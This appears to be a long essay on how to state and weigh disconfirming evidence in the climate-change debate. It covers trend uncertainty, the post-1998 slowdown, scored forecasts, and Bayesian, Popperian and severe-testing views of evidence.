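The trend in a temperature record is the slope of the straight line that fits it best. El Niños and other disturbances scatter the yearly temperatures around that line, so even if the underlying warming is perfectly steady, a few cool years near the end will make the slope too shallow. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the fitted slope and the true one. For n yearly temperatures with a scatter of s around the line,

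standard error = s × √(12 / (n³ − n)) per year.

The length of the record is cubed because the years furthest from its middle affect the slope most, and a longer record has more of these years, further out. Going from 10 years to 20 cuts the error in the slope by a factor of nearly three.

The formula treats each year's scatter as independent of the year before, but an El Niño can span two calendar years, and the ocean releases heat slowly. Warm years therefore tend to follow warm years, and ten such years hold less information than ten independent ones because each partly repeats the one before. The table below uses a scatter of 0.1 °C. Its last two columns assume, for illustration, that half of each year's departure from the line carries over into the next.

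| Length of record | Standard error, °C per decade | The same with carry-over | Chance of no warming if the true trend is 0.2 (with carry-over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.15 | about 1 in 11 |
| 15 years | 0.06 | 0.09 | about 1 in 80 |
| 20 years | 0.04 | 0.06 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The fitted slope falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95 per cent of the time. Over 10 years that margin is at least 0.22 °C per decade, so a true trend of 0.2 can look flat or twice as steep. Over eight years the standard error is 0.15 °C per decade even without carry-over, so Schmidt and Rahmstorf were right to object when people tested the IPCC's projections against the years 2000 to 2007.

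Measured temperatures behave much the same way. Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, fitted trends to every 10-year and 20-year stretch of a satellite record of the lower atmosphere that began in 1979. The 10-year trends ranged from −0.05 to +0.44 °C per decade, and the 20-year trends all lay between 0.15 and 0.25 °C per decade.

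A complete condition might read: "If NASA's surface record shows a trend below 0.05 °C per decade from January 2027 to December 2046, while carbon dioxide keeps rising and no volcano erupts on the scale of Pinatubo, I will give up human-caused warming." If the true trend is 0.2, scatter would produce such a result less than 1 per cent of the time. If there is no underlying trend, it would turn up about 80 per cent of the time. A sceptic who expects no further warming could agree, on the same odds, to be wrong if the trend exceeds 0.15. Anything between 0.05 and 0.15 would settle nothing, and the two of them should agree on that beforehand as well. (A bet forces people to work out details like these.)

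Reducing the scatter shortens the 20-year wait. If researchers can halve it by estimating and subtracting the effect of El Niño, 13 years of data will be enough instead of 20.

### Two published rules and their misquotations

Climate scientists have published numbers of this kind. *State of the Climate in 2008* (Thorne, 2009) includes a short piece by Jeff Knight of the Met Office and eight colleagues, who asked whether the previous decade's temperatures had falsified climate predictions. They first removed the estimated effect of El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, from the HadCRUT3 temperature record. The adjusted record fit the predictions less well, because the decade had started in a strong La Niña and recovery from it accounted for all the warming between 1999 and 2008. The adjusted trend was 0.00 ± 0.05 °C per decade.

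Knight and colleagues then looked at ten simulations from one climate model, all with long-term warming of 0.15 to 0.25 °C per decade. After the same adjustment, flat stretches of a decade or less were common, but those of 15 years or more fell outside the range that held 95 per cent of the simulated trends. They concluded that it would take an absence of warming that long "to create a discrepancy with the expected present-day warming rate".

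This is very nearly a stated disconfirmer. It gives a length, a threshold and a method of adjustment, and the researchers applied it to three named datasets. It would refute a warming rate of about 0.2 °C per decade. Fifteen flat years would be a serious problem for high climate sensitivity (claim 3), but they would not by themselves show that people had caused less than half of the warming since 1950. The sceptical writer Chip Knappenberger, on the blog MasterResource, thought that the method mixed in other sources of variation and so made flat decades look too common. This is the right kind of criticism because it concerns how often a flat decade should happen.

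Net Zero Watch's *No Global Warming For 15 Years* quotes the researchers' sentence accurately but applies it to different data. It uses HadCRUT4, the successor to HadCRUT3, for the 15 years from 1997 to 2011, and doesn't adjust for El Niño. Without that adjustment the trend is lower, because a very strong El Niño warmed 1998, near the beginning, and La Niñas cooled several years near the end. *Global Surface Warming Since 1995* (dana1981, 2012) reports trends of 0.14 to 0.20 °C per decade for 1995 to 2010 after removing the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, so on those figures the condition was far from met.

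Net Zero Watch also went from "no statistically significant trend" to saying that temperature had "remained constant". By the usual convention, a trend is statistically significant if its 95 per cent range excludes zero. dana1981 gives the trend since 1995 in data from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, as 0.095 °C per decade, plus or minus 0.12. That range, from about −0.03 to 0.22, includes both zero and the 0.2 that the IPCC had projected, so it would have been just as true to say that the trend did not differ significantly from the forecast.

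Phil Jones, who ran the University of East Anglia's climate unit, had offered a looser condition. Net Zero Watch quotes an email in which he wrote that "the no upward trend has to continue for a total of 15 years" before climate scientists would worry. Griffith (2010) recounts that when the BBC later asked Jones whether there had been no significant warming since 1995, he replied, "Yes, but only just". The trend for 1995 to 2009 was upward, at 0.12 °C per decade, so on those figures his condition had not been met. But he had named neither a dataset nor a start date, so a sceptic could reasonably argue that the rule allowed starting in 1998.

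The other figure people cite is 17 years, from a 2011 study by Santer and colleagues. They compared satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere with simulations in which nothing outside the climate system changed. The average measured trend was about the same size as the typical simulated trend over 10 years, and nearly four times as large over 32 years. Beyond 17 years, it exceeded 95 per cent of the simulated trends, so they concluded that a record of "at least 17 years" is needed to identify a human effect.

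Christopher Monckton, a British sceptic, turned this into a "17-year test" that the models would fail if the temperature did not rise in that time (quoted in HotWhopper, 2013). But the minimum time needed to detect an effect is different from a deadline by which it must appear. A doctor may say that bathroom scales need at least two weeks to show whether a diet is working. If they show no change on the fifteenth day, that doesn't necessarily mean the diet has failed. To judge that, the patient would need to know how often a diet that works shows no change after two weeks.

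Santer's figures give a rough answer to the equivalent question, and it is more favourable to Monckton than his critics were. If 5 per cent of internal swings over 17 years are big enough to match the average warming trend, then about 5 per cent should be big enough to cancel it. A flat 17 years would therefore be a 1-in-20 event if the underlying warming were steady, which makes it mild evidence against steady warming.

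However, that holds only if somebody chose the 17 years in advance. Sou (2014) describes how, by February 2014, Monckton was reporting no warming "at all" in one satellite dataset for the 17 years and 5 months since September 1996. A length like that comes from working backwards to the earliest month that still gives a flat line. With several datasets and dozens of possible starting months, a 1-in-20 result is fairly likely to turn up somewhere.

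### The slowdown after 1998

The Australian geologist Bob Carter said in 2006 that global warming had stopped in 1998. John Christy, who co-wrote the Department of Energy's 2025 report, later told Congress that the temperature had "failed to warm over the past 15 years", in testimony that Skeptical Science quotes. In 2015 Tracinski wrote in The Federalist that nobody had predicted the "17-year-long temperature plateau".

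They had some reason to say so. In 2013 the IPCC itself put the warming from 1998 to 2012 at about 0.05 °C per decade, compared with 0.12 °C for 1951 to 2012. But the evidence that warming had stopped, rather than slowed, was always poor. RealClimate describes a study in which researchers relabelled the temperatures as world agricultural output and showed them to experts, along with Carter's statement reworded to match. The experts found that the figures contradicted the statement.

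The start year explains some of the slowdown. If the first year of a record is 0.2 °C above the trend, as a strong El Niño can make it, a 15-year trend comes out 0.05 °C per decade too low, and a 30-year trend only 0.01 too low. Adding 0.05 back to the IPCC's figure gives about 0.10, still only half what the IPCC had projected.

Incomplete data also explain some of the apparent slowdown in warming. HadCRUT4 had few stations in the Arctic, which was warming faster than anywhere else. Stefan (2013), in *Global Warming Since 1997 Underestimated by Half*, reported that when two researchers used satellite measurements to help fill the gaps, the trend since 1997 more than doubled. According to Skeptical Science, the same method gives a trend of about 0.14 °C per decade for 1997 to 2015. In June 2015 NOAA revised its own record, and its researchers concluded that the rate of warming had not fallen.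 HotWhopper (2015) gives the revised rates as 0.116 °C per decade for 2000 to 2014 and 0.113 for 1950 to 1999.

A sceptic may find it suspicious that the awkward result disappeared when scientists revised the data. Revisions are often improvements, and leaving out the Arctic was a real fault. But people who expect a particular answer may look harder for faults that hide it than for ones that produce it. Anyone stating a condition should therefore say whether later versions of the dataset will count, and preferably name a second dataset from another group.

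NOAA's choice of comparison is also open to criticism because it includes 1950 to the early 1970s, when temperatures barely rose. Including those years lowers the earlier rate and makes a later slowdown harder to see. From the 1970s the surface had warmed at nearly 0.2 °C per decade. Even the revised rate of 0.116 °C per decade is slower than that, though with only 15 years of data the difference is within the margin of error. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), cite an analysis that found the slowdown statistically insignificant at every point.

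Some sceptics also argued that no climate model could produce such a period. RealClimate replied in 2009 that individual simulations did contain similar short-term trends, although they could not reproduce the timing. The HadCRUT3 trend for 1998 to 2009 was 0.06 ± 0.14 °C per decade, which was compatible with both no warming and the projected rate. This was a good reply to the claim that the models had failed, but it also means that those 12 years gave the models little support.

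Every year since 2015 has been exceptionally warm, which settles the question of whether warming had stopped. Knight and colleagues had expected warming to "resume in the next few years", which was correct but a little early, since the run of records began only in 2014. The sceptics who took the slowdown for the end of warming made a falsifiable claim that turned out to be false.

The IPCC's 2021 report showed the trends for 1998 to 2012 beside the models' trends for 2012 to 2026 (*Cross-Chapter Box 3.1, Figure 1*). Fixing the second period in advance was good practice, and it closes at the end of this month. But it began with a La Niña and is ending with a strong El Niño, so the measured trend will probably exaggerate the warming, the opposite of the bias from starting in 1998. Anyone who objected to starting in 1998 should also object to treating this trend as the underlying rate.

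### Forecasts old enough to score

Tracinski's wait of 20 or 30 years for new forecasts is reasonable, because the standard error over 20 years is small enough to distinguish a trend of 0.2 °C per decade from no trend. He didn't specify how accurate the forecasts must be, but two standard errors would be a suitable margin, or roughly 0.12 °C per decade over 20 years with carry-over included. Several existing forecasts are already old enough to test, or nearly so.

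| Forecast | Rate forecast, °C per decade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| James Hansen of NASA, 1988, middle scenario | 0.25 for 1984–2008 | 0.19 or 0.22, depending on the index |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.15 to 0.3 for 1990–2005 | About 0.2 |
| IPCC, 2007 | About 0.2 for the next two decades | About 0.3 up to 2025 |

Hansen's forecast, which RealClimate scored in 2008, was too warm, though within the margin. It assumed about 10 per cent more forcing than occurred. Correcting for that lowers the forecast to about 0.23, which is still a fifth higher than the lower of the two measured rates.

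In 2007 the IPCC assessed its own 1990 forecast, in a passage that *On the AR4's projected 0.2C/decade temperature increase* (2014) reproduces. The forecast passed, but this was not a severe test because its range was wide and 15 years is short. The 2007 forecast of 0.2C per decade is more precise, and its period ends in about a year. Foster and Rahmstorf's results imply warming of about 0.2C per decade until 2013 or 2014 and about 0.36C per decade since then, or roughly 0.3C per decade overall. The forecast will therefore probably prove too low, although sceptics dismissed it in 2012 as far too warm.

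Other forecasts did worse. In 2008 Keenlyside and colleagues predicted that natural variability might prevent any warming over the following decade. RealClimate, whose writers had offered a bet against the forecast, reported in 2015 that it had failed. A rival forecast by Smith and colleagues in 2007 predicted that at least half of the years after 2009 would be warmer than the warmest year then on record. Most of the years from 2010 to 2014, when the forecast ended, were not, although every year since 2015 has been.

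The models have also predicted warming less accurately in the lower atmosphere than at the surface. Bailey reported in Reason that Christy had compared 102 model predictions with measurements and found the models' response two to five times too strong. Santer and colleagues found that the average trend in an earlier set of models was 1.35 to 1.55 times the measured trend, depending on the satellite dataset. They objected that Christy had arrived at an earlier ratio of three by removing the effects of El Niño and volcanoes from the measurements but not from the models. That is a serious flaw in the comparison. But their own figures show the models warming too much at every length of record they tried, which they attributed partly to cooling influences that many of the simulations had left out.

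Bailey also cited two forecasts from early 2015 as examples of falsifiable predictions. The first was that the slowdown would probably last only until the end of the decade, and that around 2020 the oceans would begin to release heat and surface temperatures would rise rapidly. The slowdown was temporary, as forecast, but rapid warming came about five years early, and 2015 was already a record year. The forecast was also wrong about the mechanism, because the ocean as a whole has kept gaining heat.

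The second forecast was that the rate of warming would reach 0.25 °C per decade by 2020. As Bailey reported it, the forecast didn't specify a length of record, and the result depends on that length. If "the rate" means the slope of a smoothed curve around 2020, the forecast passes or comes very close, because Foster and Rahmstorf's two methods put the latest rate at 0.25 to 0.29 and at 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade. It falls short over several decades, since the trend from 1971 to 2025 is only 0.20 °C per decade.

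These scores mainly concern how fast the planet warms, so Tracinski could accept the IPCC's surface forecasts as accurate and still ask for other evidence about the cause.

### Has warming accelerated?

Climate scientists now disagree about whether recent warming reflects a lasting change in the rate. Foster and Rahmstorf tested five surface temperature datasets against the hypothesis that the rate has been constant since 1970. They could not reject it at the 95 per cent level in the unadjusted data. After they subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, all five datasets showed an acceleration with more than 98 per cent confidence, and the best-fitting date for the change was 2013 or 2014.

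They took precautions that many people on both sides of the argument over the slowdown had not. They allowed for persistence from year to year. Because they had picked the date of the change from the data, they also simulated records with a constant trend to see how large a change of slope chance alone could produce. They had published the basic method of adjustment in 2011, so they did not invent it to find an acceleration, although they have modified it since. Without the very hot years 2023 and 2024, however, only two of the five datasets still reach 95 per cent.

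Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, thought the methods generally sound but pointed out that the adjustment is an estimate and the tests do not include its uncertainty. If some of El Niño's warmth remains in the adjusted figures for 2023 and 2024, the confidence is too high. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge this possibility. Lenssen also found that warming in climate models averages 0.18 °C per decade between 2000 and 2012 and 0.30 °C per decade between 2013 and 2025. The individual simulations overlap so much that an acceleration of this size would be hard to detect in a single record, which is all we have for the real planet.

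The size of the acceleration is even less certain than its existence. A smooth curve and a line with one bend both fit better than a straight line, but they give incompatible rates for the last decade. Zeke Hausfather, who tracks global temperature, has put the current rate at 0.26 to 0.28 °C per decade, according to Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*. Sinclair was writing about a newer paper that found 0.40 °C per decade for 2011 to 2025, twice the rate for 1971 to 2025. He was cautious about this result because the earlier period includes the slowdown and the later one includes a big jump in temperature around the El Niño of 2015–16. Andrew Dessler, who co-edited the scientists' review of the Department of Energy's report, has said that a definite answer might take 30 years of data. Headlines already give a figure, as in McLendon (2026), *Global Warming Has Nearly Doubled in Speed Since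 2010, Major Report Finds*.

Dessler is applying the standard that climate scientists applied to the slowdown. They held that 15 years were too few to show that warming had stopped, and without adjustment 15 years are also too few to show that its rate has doubled. Sceptics who thought the slowdown was a grave problem for the models can't consistently dismiss 15 years of fast warming as noise.

An acceleration would not be surprising if humans are causing the warming. Foster and Rahmstorf did not investigate the cause, but they describe cleaner air as the leading hypothesis, since fewer aerosols now offset the warming from greenhouse gases. They cite an estimate that climate forcing from human activity grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s. If the hypothesis is right, part of the acceleration should fade once there is little aerosol left to remove.

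Both sides of this dispute could still set a test on future temperatures by agreeing now on the datasets, the method of adjustment and a dividing line of 0.28 °C per decade. The test would distinguish a continuing rate of 0.36 from a return to 0.20. If adjustment halves the scatter, the standard error of the trend over the 15 years from 2027 to 2041 will be about 0.045 °C per decade, even with carry-over from one year to the next. The two rates would then lie more than three standard errors apart.

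## Give each observation a weight: the Bayesian account

Two sceptics may agree in advance that a cooling stratosphere would be evidence for human-caused warming. Once it has cooled, one might become slightly less sceptical while the other becomes convinced. Bayes' theorem is a rule for calculating how much each should change their view.

The probability that a person gives a claim before taking in some evidence is called the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 makes the odds 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Then

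posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. If the observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, as *Significance Tests in Climate Science* (2010) points out for data too noisy to show anything. Melting glaciers have a ratio close to 1 when the question is what caused the warming.

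### An invented sceptic

The numbers in this example are made up. A woman gives human-caused warming a probability of 0.2 and natural warming 0.8, and by "natural" she means the sun. She hasn't heard what the stratosphere has done. She thinks it would have cooled with probability 0.95 if people caused the warming, and with probability 0.05 if the sun did. (The odd 5 per cent allows for faulty satellites and other surprises.)

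Then she learns that it has cooled. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so her odds go from 0.25 to 4.75, which is a probability of about 0.83. If it had not cooled, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and her odds would have fallen to about 0.013. Her probability would also have been about 0.013, because odds and probability are almost equal when they are small.

She started with a 0.05 probability of cooling if the sun was responsible, and ended with a 0.17 probability that the sun was responsible. Newspapers confused these two quantities when they reported Lovejoy's result. A significance test supplies something like the 0.05. To get the 0.17, she also needed her prior and the probability of cooling if people were the cause.

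### What she should expect before she looks

Before hearing the news, she can work out how probable it is that the stratosphere has cooled. It is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, which leaves 0.77 for no cooling. Her average posterior, weighted by these chances, is

0.23 × 0.826 + 0.77 × 0.013 ≈ 0.20.

That equals her prior, as it would for any numbers she chose. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a low probability of strong evidence in one direction must be balanced by a high probability of weak evidence in the other. Her probability has a 23 per cent chance of rising by 0.63 and a 77 per cent chance of falling by 0.19, so the expected changes cancel. If she expected the evidence to make her more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced.

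It follows that anyone who would count an observation in favour of a claim must count its absence against the claim, though the two can carry very different weights. Suppose a sceptic would take a leaked email in which scientists admitted faking the data as overwhelming evidence of fraud. If a fraud had only a 1 in 10 chance of producing such an email, then the lack of one multiplies the odds of fraud by about 0.9, a small change in the scientists' favour. The same rule applies to climate scientists. If they would have counted shrinking Antarctic sea ice as evidence for their models, they had to count the growth that Bailey mentioned at least slightly against the models.

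Meurer, Buschow and colleagues (2026), in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, weighed the evidence from European summers between 1940 and 2025 in this way. They used simulations from nine climate models to estimate how probable each summer's daily pattern of heat was with and without human influences, then multiplied the yearly ratios of these probabilities to get the total weight of evidence. An unremarkable summer could have a ratio below 1, which counted against human influence, but the total very strongly favoured it, especially after 2000. When they removed the general rise in temperature and looked only at whether hot spells had changed in other ways, they found no reliable signal for or against human influence.

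Multiplying ratios is valid only if each new observation adds information that the earlier ones did not. Meurer and colleagues treated every summer as independent of the one before, so if a slow natural cycle missing from the models warmed many summers, its effect could be counted many times. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, show that if July and August share the same warming and are closely correlated, knowing July's temperature can halve the logarithm of August's ratio. An August that would have multiplied the odds by 16 on its own would then multiply them by only 4.

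### Three ways to stay put

The unknown natural cycle is unfalsifiable because its defender can say that it makes any temperature as probable as greenhouse gases do. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so somebody who starts out 80 per cent sure of the cycle will stay 80 per cent sure, and no observation can support it either.

This defence is hard to keep up honestly, because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a claim that allows for many outcomes gains less support when one of them occurs. If the cycle is as likely to cool the planet over the next 20 years as to warm it, the probability of warming under that explanation is only 0.5. Under human-caused warming it is nearly 1, so if the planet warms, the odds shift against the cycle by a factor of about two.

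*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) shows how much less support a vague hypothesis gains than a specific one when the results fit both perfectly. Its example is an imagined trial of two treatments for trauma. The vague hypothesis put one treatment's success rate below 50 per cent and the other's above it, while the specific hypothesis put the rates at 20 to 30 and 70 to 80 per cent. Each was compared with the assumption that any rates were equally likely. With only four patients per treatment, the results favoured the specific hypothesis by a factor of 4.4. With twenty per treatment, they favoured the vague one by a factor of 3.9. But the specific hypothesis loses support much faster if the results fall outside its range.

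A person who holds a claim without stating what would count against it has a different problem. She hasn't assigned the likelihoods, so she can choose them after seeing the evidence. Suppose the invented sceptic had never written down her 0.05. When she hears that the stratosphere has cooled, she decides that a brighter sun would probably have cooled it too, so the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and she stays at 0.2. If it had warmed, she would have said that a brighter sun should do exactly that, and dropped to 0.013. She could become more sceptical but never less, so on average she would end up below her prior, which violates the theorem. Either answer might be reasonable alone, but she can't give both, because if a brighter sun makes cooling probable, it makes warming improbable.

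The remaining way to be immovable is to start with a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, but a very small prior can be overcome. Someone who gives human-caused warming one chance in a million, and then makes five independent observations that each have a likelihood ratio of 19 in its favour, will end up with a probability of about 0.71. Few people who say "nothing could convince me" have chosen a prior of 0, and many are just annoyed. One can ask whether they would bet their house against a penny that they are right. The same goes for anyone who calls human-caused warming a fact and means that no observation could count against it.

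### Popper, Bayes and severe tests

Popper's account and the Bayesian one differ on what a stated disconfirmer is and what a successful prediction achieves. The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a third account in *Severe Testing* (2025). She judges a claim by how thoroughly it has been tested rather than by how probable it is.

| | Popper | Bayesian | Severe testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated disconfirmer is | an observation that the claim forbids. | an observation that is less probable under the claim than under its rival. | a result that would be improbable if the claim were true, from a test likely to expose it if false. |
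| A successful prediction | leaves the claim standing but no more probable. | makes the claim more probable. | supports the claim, if the test would probably have caught it out. |
| Stating the test beforehand | is necessary for a real test. | doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but prevents people from choosing it afterwards. | matters if choosing afterwards would make a false claim likelier to pass. |

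In Bayesian terms, an observation that a claim forbids has probability 0 if the claim is true, so observing it reduces the claim's posterior probability to 0. Hardly any condition in the climate dispute is that strict. The previous section suggested that a climate scientist should give up the claim of human-caused warming after a 20-year trend below 0.05 °C per decade. Such a trend would be roughly a hundred times more probable if there were no underlying warming than if the true rate were 0.2 °C per decade. A scientist who had been 99 per cent sure of continued warming at that rate would be left at about even odds. One who had been 99.9 per cent sure would still be about 90 per cent sure, and should ask for a longer record before promising to give up the claim.

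Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. People decide whether to accept it by agreed rules, and others may later overturn their decision. The two sides could similarly agree to treat any result that a hypothesis gives less than a 1 per cent chance as forbidden by that hypothesis. This rule is easier to hold someone to in public than a posterior probability. But it treats a result just past the threshold the same as one far beyond it, so it is a poorer guide to what to believe.

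Popper's account and the Bayesian one use similar arithmetic but differ on whether evidence can support a claim. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, gives Popper's measure of a test's severity as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. With the invented sceptic's figures, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.23, or about 4.1. Multiplying her prior of 0.2 by the ratio gives her posterior of about 0.83, but Popper refused to multiply the ratio by a prior.

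One of Popper's reasons was that a universal law covers infinitely many cases, and he gave all such laws a probability of zero. If a Bayesian did the same, no evidence could ever raise a law's probability. This reason doesn't apply to human-caused warming, which is a claim about one planet over some 75 years. Popper's refusal also makes Bailey's question hard to answer. A strict follower of Popper could say what would refute the solar explanation, but could not name any evidence that would make human-caused warming more probable.

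For Mayo, evidence supports a claim only if the test would probably have found the claim false if it were false. In one of her examples, engineers take 100 temperature measurements of the water leaving a plant, and the average is 152 °F with a standard error of 1. If the true temperature were 150 or less, they would have got an average below 152 about 98 per cent of the time, so the claim "above 150" has passed a severe test. The claim "above 153" has not, because if the temperature were 153, they would have got an average below 152 only 16 per cent of the time.

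Van Dongen and colleagues object that the figure would still be 16 per cent if the water were normally at 100 °F, even though a reading of 152 would then obviously call for emergency measures. Mayo replies that a temperature of 153 fits the reading far better than 100 does, but that this is no evidence that the water is above 153, because 152 fits better still. One can accept her reply and still take emergency measures, because 152 is already high enough to justify them.

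Mayo's main complaint against Bayesians concerns searching through data for a favourable result. Monckton looked for the earliest month from which a satellite record showed no warming. Mayo would ask how often such a search finds a long flat stretch when the planet is steadily warming. If it often does, the flat stretch is poor evidence against warming. A likelihood ratio calculated for those 17 years alone does not account for the search. The best Bayesian reply is that Monckton's critics should calculate it for the whole record, because the years he left out are evidence too. That works when the rest of the data are available. When someone reports only the successful result of a search, a Bayesian also has to ask how probable that report was, which is close to Mayo's question.

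Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the likelihood ratio ignores how severe the test was. They think severity belongs in the design of a test, where researchers can choose specific, contrasting hypotheses and limit the chance of misleading results. If the rival hypothesis is true, the chance of a ratio of 19 or more in favour of the claim is guaranteed to be at most 1 in 19. In the invented example it is 1 in 20. But Mayo notes that this guarantee covers only two fully specified hypotheses, named in advance, one of which must be true.

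Rubin argues that registering a test in advance helps people judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in Popper's, because Popper's ratio depends only on the content of the hypothesis and the evidence. Rubin is right about the ratio, but Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory, and such an agreement is useful even if it leaves the ratio unchanged. Rubin also argues that if researchers may depart from a registered plan whenever the data seem to justify it, nobody can tell how often the procedure would go wrong. The same applies to disconfirming conditions stated in advance, so "unless a volcano the size of Pinatubo erupts" is a better exception to include than "unless something unusual happens".

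### Does it matter which came first?

When a hypothesis fits facts that people already knew, philosophers say it *accommodates* them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a dispute, dating from the nineteenth century, over whether predicting a fact supports a hypothesis more than accommodating it does. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill but explained why Whewell's view is tempting. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that the extra support comes from that reason.

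A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher suggests that a Bayesian can disagree with Mill and give extra weight to predictions made in advance, even though a likelihood ratio doesn't include the date of a prediction. One man watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second man more about the last toss. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method of predicting, while copying down 99 results is not.

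Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, find the same thing in a murder case based closely on a real one. The defendant says he only witnessed the stabbing, and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1 per cent of the city's population. DNA from an unidentified bloodstain is of a type much more common among Samoans than in most other populations. The defendant's story looks fairly credible if he told it before anyone knew about the DNA, but if he had already read the DNA report, he may have invented a killer to match it.

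Their figures show why. If a Samoan did it, the defendant would certainly say so, whether or not he had seen the report. If the defendant did it himself, they put the chance that he would name a Samoan at 5 per cent before he has seen the report and 100 per cent afterwards. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 if he made it before seeing the report and 1 if he made it afterwards. The order matters because, once he had seen the report, he could have taken the story from it.

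John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that it matters scientifically whether the theory or the evidence came first. He asks whether people needed the fact to fill in part of the theory. If they did, the fact supports the completed theory only if there are separate grounds for the theory's core. Lovejoy, for instance, used measured temperatures to find a slope of 2.33 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. We can infer the slope from the temperatures if carbon dioxide is responsible for the trend, but the fit is weak evidence that it is. The case for natural cycles of 20 and 60 years has the same weakness, because their proposer took the strength of the cycles from the temperature record.

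By contrast, nobody needed measurements of stratospheric cooling to predict it. On Worrall's view, the cooling would be just as good evidence if satellites had measured it before Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 model. In practice, though, outsiders can seldom check what went into a model and what its builders quietly adjusted. If the prediction was published before the measurements, they don't have to. This may be why lying about having predicted a result seems serious. One philosopher quoted in *State of the field* thought it "akin to fabricating experimental results".

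Known facts also cause a technical difficulty for Bayesians. If a sceptic already knows that the stratosphere has cooled, she gives the cooling a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so it can't change her confidence in any of them. The usual solution is to ask what she would have expected if she hadn't known. The question is sensible but hard to answer, because people are bad at ignoring what they know. She can more easily give an honest likelihood for something nobody has measured yet.

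### Where the numbers come from

The most common objection to the Bayesian account is that the prior is arbitrary, since nobody can prove that the invented sceptic should have started at 0.2. One reply is that the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates. Learning of the cooling moved the sceptic from 0.2 to 0.83, and it would move a climate scientist who started at 0.95 to 0.997. Another independent observation with the same ratio would take the sceptic to 0.99. This reply holds only if the two agree on the likelihoods, and people who distrust each other's sources often don't.

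Another reply is to publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. With a ratio of 19, only a reader who had given human-caused warming a probability below 0.05 would still think natural warming more probable. But Mayo points out that this does not remove priors entirely. If a hypothesis covers a range of values, somebody must decide how to spread the probability within it. For climate sensitivity, spreading belief evenly from 0 to 10 °C gives a 40 per cent chance of a value above 6 °C before anyone has looked at the data, and spreading it from 0 to 20 °C gives 70 per cent. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* reports that many studies put that chance at more than 5 per cent even after accounting for the data, and treats such probabilities as the researcher's own degree of belief. Readers therefore need to know which prior the researchers used and whether a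 different one would change the result much.

Priors also carry earlier evidence forward. Buschow and colleagues describe a complaint that studies of single heatwaves start from the assumption of no human influence, as if there were no earlier evidence. With a prior, an inconclusive heatwave leaves the odds where the earlier evidence put them. But each piece of evidence can be counted only once. If the sceptic's prior of 0.2 already took account of the stratosphere, she can't also multiply her odds by 19 for it.

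A more serious objection is that the true explanation may not be on the list. Mayo borrows an example in which one white swan is taken as overwhelming evidence that 90 per cent of swans are white, because the only alternative on offer is that all swans are black. The invented sceptic made a similar mistake by treating the sun as the only natural cause. Suppose she had divided her 0.8 into 0.5 for the sun and 0.3 for an ocean cycle that warms the surface while carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere. Cooling is as probable under the ocean explanation as under human-caused warming, namely 0.95. The same news would then have left her at

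| Explanation | Prior | Probability of cooling | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| The sun | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| An ocean cycle | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The probability of human-caused warming rises to 0.38 instead of 0.83, and the ocean cycle becomes the most probable explanation. She would need a different observation, such as the heat content of the ocean, to decide between the two explanations.

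A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something else", but nobody can say how probable a cooling stratosphere is under an explanation nobody has thought of. Replacing a choice between two causes with a scale helps. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (2022) estimates how much a simulated pattern of temperature change has to be scaled up or down to match the measured one. With its preferred method, the probability of a factor of zero or less was under 5 per cent for all 112 combinations of simulations. The factor was generally below 1, so the simulated change was usually too strong. A scale allows for partial contributions, but not for an unknown cause that produces the same pattern.

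Some Bayesians also check whether the data would be surprising under every hypothesis on the list, which would suggest that the list is incomplete. According to Mayo (2013), the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi regard such checks as probes for error in her sense. Checking in this way is probably the best available answer to the problem of an incomplete list. The IPCC's method of attribution has the same problem.

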